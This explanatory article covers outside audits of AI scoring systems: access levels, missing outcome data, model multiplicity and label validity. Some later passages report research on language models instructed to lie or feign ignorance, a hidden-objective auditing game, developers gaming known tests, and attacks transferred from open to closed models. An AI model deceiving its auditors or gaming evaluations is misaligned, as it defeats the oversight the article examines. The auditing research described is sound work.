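# Third-party audits of AI systems when architecture and training data are disclosed but outputs cannot be verified

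## What an outside auditor is asked to confirm

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use AI systems to score how likely a benefit claimant is to have been overpaid, how ill a patient may become, or how well an applicant would do a job. An audit is an examination of such a system by someone who did not build it. Suppose a city uses a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, and asks an auditor whether the model's scores are right. The city hands over the model's design and the case files used to train it, but removes the names and the results of past investigations. The auditor can read the design and look for gaps and oddities in the files, but can't tell whether a score of 0.8 for a particular recipient is right without knowing whether that person was overpaid, and the city has supplied nothing that would show this.

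### What counts as an audit, and who counts as outside

Most definitions of an audit involve comparing a system with a standard. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes audits as evaluating performance against expected behaviour, within a wider process of holding somebody to account. *AI auditing* (Birhane and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", where independent means only that the assessor works separately from the engineers. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "predefined standards" instead. An audit therefore needs both a standard and a measurement to compare with it. In the welfare case, the standard is easy to state: the system should pick out the people who received too much and no one else. But the auditor has no measurement of whether it does.

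An outside auditor is anyone who examines a system without belonging to the organisation that built or runs it. A contracted auditor is one that organisation chooses and pays. A third-party auditor is one it neither chooses nor pays, such as a regulator, researcher or journalist.

Published work uses these terms in different ways, and the differences are large enough to mislead. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a hired auditor "external" and keep "third-party" for those the organisation has not hired. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, call the hired auditor "second-party". In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a second-party auditor can be a customer or a colleague from another team in the same organisation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "third-party" for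 private firms that the audited company may well be paying. Raji and colleagues, who say that usage is unsettled, give as an example of a third-party audit the human rights assessment of Myanmar for which Facebook engaged a non-profit organisation. They also say that work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as an audit.

When an audit is called "third-party", it is worth checking who chose the auditor and who funded the work, though even these facts can be disputed. Hartmann and colleagues list an audit of pymetrics' hiring software among their third-party cases, but note in a footnote that critics accused the auditors of taking the company's money, which, if true, would mean they were not independent.

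### How a model arrives at a score

A model is a procedure that turns inputs into an output. A very simple one for the welfare office might take two facts about a recipient, multiply each by a number, and add:

score = *a* × (missed appointments) + *b* × (changes of address)

The form of this sum is the model's architecture. It fixes which facts go in and how they combine, but not the values of *a* and *b*. Those values are the weights, and training sets them. The developers take a set of old case files, the training data, each with its inputs and usually a label, which here records whether the person had received too much. A program starts with arbitrary weights, scores the old cases, measures how far the scores are from the labels, adjusts the weights to shrink the gap, and repeats. The architecture with its final weights is the trained model, which can score people who were not in the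 training data. Large neural networks have millions or billions of weights instead of two, but the division between design, data and learned numbers is the same.

The weights can change which recipient scores higher. Suppose each missed appointment adds *a* = 0.2 to the score and each change of address adds *b* = 0.1. A recipient with two missed appointments and one change of address scores 0.5, while one with one missed appointment and two changes of address scores 0.4. Swapping the weights reverses the order, though the architecture stays the same. Cen and Alur describe the architecture without weights as a skeleton: it shows, for instance, that a hiring system sorts applicants by job category, scores them between 0 and 1 and then applies a cut-off, but it does not determine how the system behaves.

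Outcome data are separate records of what turned out to be true of the people the system scored, and they must be collected independently of the scores. Labels in the training data can look like outcome data even when they aren't. If the city's label means "an investigator demanded repayment", it records an official's decision, which may be a good or poor proxy for the fact of interest.

### Whether the program ran, whether it is right, and whom it gets wrong

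The question "Are the scores right?" combines three others: whether the declared program produced these scores from the real inputs, whether the scores correctly state or predict what they are meant to, and whether the mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

Engineers have made real progress on confirming that the declared program ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a funding agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals and keeps the model and scoring guide secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them. The model runs in a sealed region of the processor that even the computer's operating system cannot read. The hardware computes and signs a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the original changes) of the software it has loaded. For each proposal, the agency keeps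 a signed, time-stamped record containing the score and fingerprints of the submission, the cleaned-up text given to the model, the model itself and the scoring guide. An auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved versions. If everything matches, the auditor has good evidence that the approved model processed the recorded text and that nobody changed the score afterwards. Bicakci adds that none of this shows the score to be fair or scientifically correct.

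*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for a lender's credit scores, using a cryptographic proof that keeps the model hidden from the auditor. The audit returns "compliant" if the declared model produced the score and "non compliant" if it did not. Its stated purpose is to verify that the model "correctly computes" credit risk, but "correctly" here can only mean that the score is the one the approved model would give. If the approved model marks a borrower as a likely defaulter, the score is compliant even if the borrower goes on to repay every instalment.

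It is harder to confirm that an output is valid than that a procedure was followed, and an auditor can easily overlook validity among procedural questions. American forensic laboratories use software that compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA and returns a likelihood ratio, a measure of how much better the evidence fits one account of who left the DNA than another. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied five reports of tests that laboratories ran on this software before using it, and treated the tests as audits. All five could pass as compliant with the relevant national standard. The standard's developers wanted such tests to find where the software fails and to restrict its use accordingly, but none of the five set any such limit. These limits matter in court, where federal judges in at least two cases excluded the software's results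 when the samples fell outside the range that a laboratory had validated.

An auditor may also be asked whether a system's error rate differs between groups, because a good average can hide the difference. If a system scores 1,000 people and gets 50 wrong, it is 95 per cent accurate. But if all 50 belong to a minority of 100, it is wrong for half of that minority. To detect this, the auditor needs to know which scores in each group were wrong, which is not possible when the correct answers are missing.

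### Seven stages of access

In 2021, people commonly divided audits into "black-box" ones, where the auditor can only run the model, and "white-box" ones, where the auditor sees everything. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) sets out seven stages instead. Koshiyama and colleagues (2024), to whom Hartmann and colleagues credit the scheme, describe the same seven stages in more detail in *Towards algorithm auditing*. From stage 2 upwards, each stage gives the auditor everything the previous stage did and adds something.

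| Stage | What the auditor gains | What the auditor can newly do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Documents and checklists, no contact with the model | Review how the developers worked |
| 2. Model access | Permission to run the model on invented inputs | Probe for weak spots and influential variables |
| 3. Input access | The real inputs from training and validation | Compare how often the model selects each group |
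| 4. Output access | The recorded results for those inputs | Measure accuracy and error rates, overall and by group |
| 5. Parameter control | Permission to change the model's settings | Test how stable the model is when they change |
| 6. Learning objective | The goal that training pursued | Refit the model towards its actual goal |
| 7. White-box | The architecture, and so the whole system | Examine the choice of model and possible repairs |

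An auditor can assess validity only from stage 4, which adds "output access". This means access to the recorded results with which to compare the model's predictions. Koshiyama and colleagues call it "outcome access", which is clearer because the auditor can already see the model's outputs from stage 2.

With input access, the welfare auditor can run the model on the files of real recipients. Suppose the auditor uses 500 files from group A and 500 from group B, and the model flags 100 people in A and 50 in B. The selection rates are 20 and 10 per cent, and the auditor can report that gap with confidence. The auditor can also change an input slightly to see whether the score jumps, fit a simpler model to the scores to help explain them, and test whether the model reveals who was in its training data. These are useful checks on behaviour, but Akula and Garibay note that the model's performance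 is hard to assess at all without results.

The same flags could arise in either of two situations, and an auditor cannot tell which from the inputs and scores. In the first, 100 people in A and 50 in B had received too much, and the model flagged exactly those people. It made no mistakes, and the gap in selection rates reflects a real difference between the groups. In the second, 50 people in each group had received too much, and the model flagged all of them plus 50 people in A who had not. Its false positive rate, the share of people who had not received too much but were flagged anyway, is then 50 out of 450 in group A, or 11 per cent, and zero in group B.

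Access to outputs does distinguish them. The auditor can count errors, compare error rates between groups, check whether the relationship between inputs and results has changed over time, and build another model to see whether the city's is better. The error count is only as reliable as the recorded results, and if those are investigators' decisions, the auditor is measuring agreement with investigators.

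Real audits fall at different points on the scale. Hartmann and colleagues place an audit of the Austrian employment service's algorithm at process access, because the researchers had documents but not the model. They place the pymetrics audit at input access. The news organisation ProPublica had access to outcomes when it investigated COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts, and journalists who examined Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model had parameter control.

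The scale fits the auditor in the opening example badly. It includes architecture only at stage 7, after the auditor already has the results, so it has no stage for someone who has the design and training inputs but neither a running model nor any results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) handles this better by treating documents, code and training data as a separate kind of access, called "outside-the-box". This access lets an auditor evaluate the data and the developers' methods, but not run the model on a test set. The paper's definition of white-box access covers the weights and internal calculations but doesn't mention outcome data, so an auditor could have every weight of a model and still not know how often it is right.

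### Why the answers are missing

An auditor may lack correct answers to compare the system's outputs with for any of four reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Sometimes the organisation has the records an auditor needs but withholds them. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on data access for statistical audits, cites earlier work that identifies insufficient access as the main weakness of algorithm auditing. A contract or legal order requiring the organisation to release the records would solve this problem.

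Sometimes the correct answers were never recorded, often because the system's own decision prevented it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether a rejected applicant would have performed well in the job. Similarly, a city that investigates only the people its model flags learns nothing about the rest. Statisticians call outcomes observed only for selected cases selective labels. The remedy is to follow up a random sample of the cases the system would have left out, but this works only for future cases.

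Other answers do not exist yet. A score for the risk that a borrower will default on a five-year loan may take five years to check, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists delayed or unavailable answers among the ordinary conditions of auditing a system in use. Waiting solves this if somebody stores the scores now and compares them with what happens later. But the lender may have replaced the model by then, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

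Finally, an answer may be missing because people disagree in principle. ProPublica argued that COMPAS was unfair to Black defendants because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the tool satisfied a different standard, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same risk of reoffending in every group. As Vadlamani and colleagues observe, the two sides reached conflicting conclusions from the same data. The DNA software raises a related difficulty, because its likelihood ratio depends heavily on the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. Settling such a dispute requires someone with the authority to decide which standard applies, even if the auditor gets more records.

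A single system can have all four problems at once. The welfare office may refuse to release its investigation files, may never have investigated the people its model passed over, may have inquiries still open, and may disagree with claimants' lawyers over whether an honest mistake on a form should be classed with fraud. Even an auditor who obtains the files will have findings only for the people the city chose to investigate.

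## What the architecture, the training data and the trained model each show

An auditor who can't check a system's answers can still find faults in how its developers built it. Cen and Alur sort what a developer might disclose into four kinds: the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, and the trained model. Only the trained model scores people, and the other three are evidence about how it was made.

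### Training data

An auditor can start by counting how many people from each group appear in the training data. Suppose the welfare office trained its model on 10,000 case files, and only 200 of them concern people under 25. The auditor can report that the model's scores for young recipients are based on few examples. Cen and Alur identify such under-representation as a source of bias. They also warn about training data that differ from the cases the model is later used on, as would happen if the files predated a change in the benefit rules. Casper and colleagues report that researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

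An auditor can't tell from the training data what the model learned. *Auditing AI*, an earlier and less technical account by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, points out that the same dataset can produce a hiring tool that discriminates and one that doesn't, depending on how the developers use it. In the example of the 200 young recipients, the model may flag young people too often, too rarely, or about as accurately as it flags everyone else. The developers may have given those 200 files extra weight in training to make up for the shortage, but the files would look the same whether or not they had. This is why Cen and Alur doubt that strict rules about training data would achieve much. They think developers could usually follow such rules and still end up with a badly behaved model, and that it would be more useful to make developers disclose how they gathered and cleaned their data.

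Language models make the problem harder, because training on examples with one narrow flaw can change a model's behaviour on different subjects. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether such changes could be predicted from the training data. They further trained 17 models on a total of 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure whether any of 16 faults, such as flattering the user, had become more common. Forecasters then saw a sample of the training examples and a description of the model, and estimated how likely each fault was to appear.

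Chen and colleagues scored the forecasts by AUROC, which is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen case in which the fault appeared than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Leading language models, asked directly for a forecast, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A forecaster that Chen and colleagues built scored 0.80, but in addition to the data it used how often each fault had appeared in earlier training runs on other models, and how often the model in question showed the fault beforehand. An auditor who has only the dataset has neither figure.

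*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training data can pass screening for harmful content and still produce a misaligned model, meaning one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

### Training procedure and architecture

The training procedure covers the general type of model, the training goal, the settings, and how the developers chose the final version. Cen and Alur illustrate its value with Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, the company's ranking system gave a "reaction" (an emoji such as the angry face) five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's own data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The company noticed the problem only in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the training goal in 2017 could have asked the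 company to justify the fivefold weight.

That auditor would have known what to ask but could not have answered the question, because how much more misinformation users would see depended on what people posted, how they reacted and what the rest of the system did with it. In a similar example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor who learns that the developers recruited an unrepresentative group of people to produce the training examples knows which social biases to look for, but must still run the model to find out whether it has them. An auditor may also struggle to get the training procedure, which Cen and Alur regard as arguably the most valuable trade secret of the four.

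The architecture shows what goes into a system, what comes out and how its parts connect. When X, formerly Twitter, published the architecture of its recommendation system, readers learned that half the posts it showed a user came from accounts the user followed and half from other accounts. If X had promised users only posts from accounts they followed, readers could have seen that the promise was false. In the welfare case, a "postcode" field in the list of inputs would contradict an assurance that the model ignores where people live.

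But without the weights, the auditor couldn't say how much the postcode matters. Cen and colleagues even say that access to an untrained model may be a "red herring", because outsiders can determine so little from it.

### Why the same design and data can give different models

An auditor who has the training data, the training procedure and the architecture often can't work out from them what the model does, because many models can perform about equally well on the same problem and still give different answers to particular cases. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

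Part of the reason is chance, since training a neural network usually starts from random weights. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two models can disagree even after training on the same dataset when the process is partly random. For a simple design, such as the welfare sum with its two weights, training can arrive at the same weights from any starting point, but this isn't guaranteed for large neural networks. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) adds that the data can be a cause, because the labels may record inconsistent human decisions or the data may hold too little information to determine what a model should learn.

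A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose two models have the same design and the same training data, and each is 90 per cent accurate on the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Each makes 100 errors. Because there are only two possible answers, the models disagree on a case exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. So:

disagreements = errors of model 1 + errors of model 2 − 2 × (errors they share)

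Suppose two models each make 100 errors on the same 1,000 people. If they make the same 100 errors, they never disagree. If they share 40 errors, they disagree on 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 people. If they share none, they disagree on 200, so replacing one model with the other could change the answer for a fifth of the people without changing the accuracy. It could also shift the errors from one group to another, if one model's errors all concerned men and the other's all concerned women.

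Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proved the general limit. If *R* is the error rate of the best model and ε is how much worse a rival may be, then:

share of cases on which they disagree ≤ 2*R* + ε

If one model is wrong on 10% of cases (*R* = 0.1) and a second must be at least as accurate (ε = 0), the two can disagree on at most 20% of cases, or 200 in 1,000. In one small example, four simple models each use two yes-or-no facts about 100 people and get 75 of them right. Any two of the models disagree on 50 people, and nobody receives the same answer from all four.

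Marx and colleagues also searched for such competing models in the data that ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS. They found a model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one that gave a different prediction for over 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, at least one model of nearly equal accuracy would have reversed the prediction. The search was designed to find the worst cases, so two ordinary training runs may differ less. The consequences for one person can still be serious. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes how equally good medical models could rate the same patient as low, medium or high risk, leading to monitoring under one model and intensive care under another.

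The maximum possible disagreement between two models falls as they become more accurate. If two models are each 99 per cent accurate on the same 1,000 cases, they can differ on at most 20. But an auditor who doesn't have the correct answers does not know the error rate, and so cannot use this limit.

### What running the trained model adds

Multiplicity is no longer an obstacle once the auditor has the trained model, because there is only one set of weights to examine. Cen and colleagues compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and full access to crash-testing it and also inspecting every part. With black-box access, the welfare auditor can submit two files that differ only in the postcode and see whether the score changes, which the auditor could not learn from the architecture. The auditor can also test cases that have not come up yet, such as a family type that a new benefit rule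 will create.

An auditor cannot tell from the trained model why the developers built it as they did. Cen and Alur point out that much of American law takes intent into account, and a score does not show intent. They add that someone harmed by a decision may need to know the reasons behind the system's design to seek redress. An auditor also cannot tell from the model alone which of its scores are right, as journalists found when they had Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model but not the outcomes.

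### What happens when the auditor receives less than the model

Many auditors cannot run the model and must work from whatever data the organisation releases. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher measured how much this impairs one of the simplest audit tasks, estimating how differently a model treats two groups.

They simulated both sides of the audit with two datasets. As the organisation, they trained a model on 70 per cent of each dataset. As the auditor, they examined that model using the other 30 per cent. The first dataset covered 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and the model predicted with 68 per cent accuracy who would reoffend within three years. The second held 221,702 records of low-income people in New York State, and the model predicted with 77 per cent accuracy who had public health insurance.

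For parole, the researchers defined the gap between groups as the difference between the shares of Black and white people whom the model labelled as future reoffenders. For insurance, they averaged two differences between groups, one in the false positive rate and one in the share of insured people whom the model correctly identified. They repeated the exercise over 100 random splits of the data and calculated a 95 per cent range for each gap from complete audit data. Then they made the auditor's data worse in various ways and counted how many of the new estimates still fell inside that range. They did this for the models' actual gaps, which were fairly small, and again for versions in which they had made the gaps much larger.

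An auditor given only aggregates receives a table counting how many people in each group the model flagged rightly, flagged wrongly, passed rightly and passed wrongly. The organisation adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy. With the full audit sets (7,750 parole records and 66,525 insurance records), a fairly strong privacy setting kept every estimate inside the range. With 1,000 records and the same setting, only 8 to 63 per cent of estimates stayed inside it, though the researchers judged that even estimates from the smaller sets would very rarely lead an auditor to misread the gap.

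In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such tables to examine the tax administration's model for detecting childcare-benefit fraud, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But the audited organisation compiles the tables, so the auditor has to trust its figures and cannot compare groups that the tables leave out.

**Individual records with outputs.** The auditor has each person's details, group and true outcome, and either has the model's predictions or can query the model for them. The main danger is a small sample. When the true gap in the parole case was 7 percentage points to the disadvantage of Black people, more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 records, and a quarter of samples of 500, would have led an auditor to report that the model was slightly harsher on white people.

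**Individual records without outputs.** The auditor does not have the predictions and cannot run the model, but knows its type and the settings the developers used. The auditor therefore trains a copy on 70 per cent of the available records and measures the gap on the remaining 30 per cent. The table compares this with having the real outputs. It gives the share of estimates that fell inside the range, from worst to best across both datasets and both sizes of gap.

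| Defect in the auditor's data | Records with outputs | Records without outputs, model rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Only 30% of the sample available for measuring | 64–72% | 65–70% |
| Only 3% of the sample available for measuring | 18–24% | 19–26% |
| The least important input missing | 12–93% | under 1% to 66% |
| 1% of values missing from the main inputs, disadvantaged group only | 49–95% | under 1% to 65% |
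| Artificial records in place of real ones | under 1% to 7% | under 1% to 8% |

With complete data and the same number of records left for measuring, the copy did about as well as the original. This is consistent with multiplicity, because a copy can disagree with the original about many individuals and still flag a similar share of each group. However, building the copy uses most of the auditor's records. In the parole case, the auditor would have needed about 160 per cent more records to bring 90 per cent of the estimates into the range.

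Rebuilding the model was also much less robust to missing inputs. In the insurance case with the large gap, when the least important input was missing, about half of the original model's estimates stayed inside the range, but almost none of the copy's did. The researchers had also given their auditor the exact settings and data that matched the original training data, which a real auditor may not get from an uncooperative organisation.

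Artificial records, which a program generates to resemble the real ones without describing real people, did badly everywhere. One generator produced data in which the two groups looked equal however large the true gap was. An organisation could offer such records in good faith to protect privacy, and the auditor would then clear a biased model.

In all of these simulations, the auditor had the true outcomes. Without them, an auditor who has the outputs can compare only selection rates. The auditor also can't rebuild the model, because training a copy requires labels, which the city in the opening example had removed from its files.

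### How much access is enough

Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor should insist on. Cen and Alur argue for black-box access as the minimum, because it tests the model people will face, the same tests still work after the developers change the architecture, and the company keeps its trade secrets. They accept that some audits need more access, and work out how much by treating an audit as a hypothesis test.

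Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the choice of inputs affects the findings. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also cannot tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from a filter on its inputs or outputs.

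With the weights, an auditor can calculate which change to an input would alter the output most, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on closed models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, by using this kind of calculation to develop an attack on an open model and then reusing it. They also discuss a language model that may pander to its user's politics. Queries can only produce examples in which the model does or does not seem to pander. An auditor who can see the model's internal calculations can check whether they contain any sign of the user's politics. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

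They also want auditors to have the development records, including the developers' own test results, so that an outside auditor can examine what the developers did not test.

Both papers say that black-box access misses some faults, and they differ mostly in the kind of fault they focus on. Cen and Alur's main example is the rate at which a hiring tool selects people from different groups, which an auditor can estimate from a decent sample of queries. Casper and colleagues worry about faults that are rare or hidden. If a fault appears on one input in a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 inputs at random has about a 99 per cent chance of missing it.

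Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this dispute experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Cen also co-wrote the paper arguing for black-box access as the minimum.) For each of three audit tasks, they trained a detector, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor may see and produces the audit's answer. They varied how many queries the auditor could make, how large the detector was, and how far into the model the auditor could look. A neural network calculates its output in a series of steps called layers. The lowest level of access gave only the final answer, the next added the numerical scores behind it, and further levels opened the layers one at a time, starting with those nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times.

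**Estimating a gap between groups.** The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, with gaps of different sizes between two groups' average predictions. The detector estimated the gap using 4 to 100 queries. Looking inside the model reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 would mean a positive prediction for everyone in one group and no one in the other. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the detector was reasonably large. This result supports Cen and Alur, but the task suits black-box access. A gap in predictions depends only on the model's outputs, so enough queries will always reveal it, which is not true of a gap in error rates.

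The researchers tested whether an auditor can catch a dishonest developer who sometimes returns the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. They used 1,500 small models and chose substitute inputs that changed the answer but kept it plausible. A detector that saw only the answers scored an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Seeing the score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Seeing the layer nearest the output added a further 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing.

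One argument for black-box access, made by Cen and Alur, is that the results are sure to reflect how a system would behave in practice. This is true only if the responses come from the model in use, so an auditor with black-box access also needs proof that they do.

The last task, detecting lies, used four openly available language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. Each detector learned from between 100 and 3,000 exchanges in which a user asks one of these models whether a statement is true, and the model has instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right.

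Detectors given only the text of the reply performed very differently across models, with an AUROC of 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. Extra data did not fully make up for missing access. Detectors given 3,000 exchanges but no layers averaged 0.90, while those given 100 exchanges and one layer averaged 0.92.

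Those figures are for the kind of lie the detectors were trained on. The researchers then tried the same detectors on unfamiliar kinds. In one, a user announces a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer. In another, the model responds to similar pressure by picking an answer it would not normally give. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. This means that, given one lie and one honest reply, the detectors on average rated the lie as more suspicious 99% of the time when the kind of lie was familiar and 67% of the time when it was not. On the deliberately altered answers, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as chance.

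More training data generally made the detectors slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, and more access did the same for some kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had learned features specific to the training material, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

This drop matters a great deal to an auditor who has no correct answers, because to train a detector, somebody must already know which replies are lies, which responses are substitutes or how large each gap is. The researchers knew because they had made the substitutions themselves or had labelled transcripts, and they say they intend the method for controlled research, not for auditors in the field. An auditor could train a detector on a public collection of lies and then apply it to the system under audit, but it would have to recognise unfamiliar lies, which it did badly. Even a perfect lie detector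 would miss honest mistakes, because it picks out answers that contradict what the model otherwise gives as true, and a model can be consistently wrong.

A 2025 experiment gives more support to Casper and colleagues. In this auditing game, cited by Goyal and colleagues, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not. This was one contest, and the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of them it needed. It does suggest that training data may be much more useful to an auditor who can also examine the finished model than to one who has only the files. Also, training puts a hidden objective into a model, so the weights and the data can hold evidence of it. To find out whether the city paid a particular recipient too much, the auditor would have to look outside the model for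 facts about that recipient.

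## Deciding what would make an output valid

Before looking for facts about a welfare recipient, the auditor has to decide which facts would make the score right. Suppose the city says its model scores the risk of fraud. Of 100 recipients with high scores, 60 were overpaid, and 15 of those 60 cheated on purpose. The high scores are correct for 60 people if a high score means "overpaid" and for 15 if it means "committed fraud". Collecting more records won't settle which figure the auditor should report, and an auditor who chooses the meaning after seeing both figures can make the model look good or bad.

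Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had a model that used inaccuracies in claims as a stand-in for fraud, which lumped deliberate cheating together with honest mistakes. Fraud is hard to establish because it depends on intent, as Coston (2026) notes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*.

### Validity and reliability

Social scientists have long dealt with this problem because they study things like intelligence and social class, which no instrument can read directly. They call such a thing a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it claims to capture. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied the idea to computational systems and split it into seven aspects, which they treat as matters of degree. Three of them matter most here.

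A measure has content validity if it covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that never lead to an arrest. An auditor can find a fault like this just by reading the developers' definition of the label.

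Predictive validity concerns whether a score correlates with other things that should be related to the construct and that the developers did not build into the score. Ordinary accuracy only compares a model's predictions with the label it was trained to predict. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, give the example of a child-welfare tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Its evaluators found that children with higher scores were also at higher risk of later going to hospital with an injury. This is some evidence that the score reflects harm to children as well as the agency's habits.

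Discriminant validity concerns whether the score is really tracking something else. A questionnaire for depression lacks it if the answers mostly reveal anxiety.

Reliability is a separate property. A reliable measure gives the same result when the thing it measures has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A model of teacher effectiveness scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though he is unlikely to have improved that much.

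Coston and colleagues treat validity as a precondition for judging fairness. If nobody knows what a score measures, a difference in scores between two groups is hard to interpret. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's scheme to language models used as judges.

### A health score that predicted its label well

In the 2010s, American health systems used risk scores to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offered extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool, which then became the best-known example of a score that looked valid but measured the wrong thing.

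The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the tool, and had no contact with its manufacturer until they had finished. The hospital's data included the inputs, scores and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

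The developers had trained the model to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and Black and white patients with similar scores did have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients' costs averaged $5,147 and white patients' $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores with the label, as most tests of accuracy do, would have found little wrong.

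Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same score. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the programme's cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

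This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients who were just as ill. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. For example, two patients might have the same four illnesses, but one costs $9,000 a year and the other, who lives far from a clinic and misses appointments, costs $7,200. A model that predicted cost perfectly would wrongly rank the first patient as needing more help.

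Inspecting the architecture would not have revealed this. The model took in age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race, and that omission might have reassured an auditor. To test how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

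| What the model learned to predict | Share of all costs these patients incurred | Share of all active chronic conditions they had | Share of these patients who were Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well on all the outcomes, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. The researchers built all three the same way, so an auditor who saw only the design could not have told them apart.

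The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own set of 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Working with the researchers, it then changed the label to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

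An auditor with the training data would have been better placed, because the label column held costs. But that alone would not have shown that the label was a bad choice, and the company had a decent defence of it. Sicker patients do cost more on average, the programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading tools, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. It took health records to show that the choice did harm, and how much. A small sample of records may be enough, since *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for finding the least distorted of these three labels using 1,024 patients.

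### How a label departs from the thing of interest

Spending is an example of a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for what people care about. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists five ways such a label can mislead.

The health case is an example of measurement error, where the label differs systematically from the thing it represents. Another example, from Guerdan and colleagues, is managers' reviews, which employers use as a proxy for job performance. Measurement error can occur with any label. The other four problems arise only when someone's earlier decision affected the outcome or whether anyone recorded it, as is usual in welfare, hiring and medicine.

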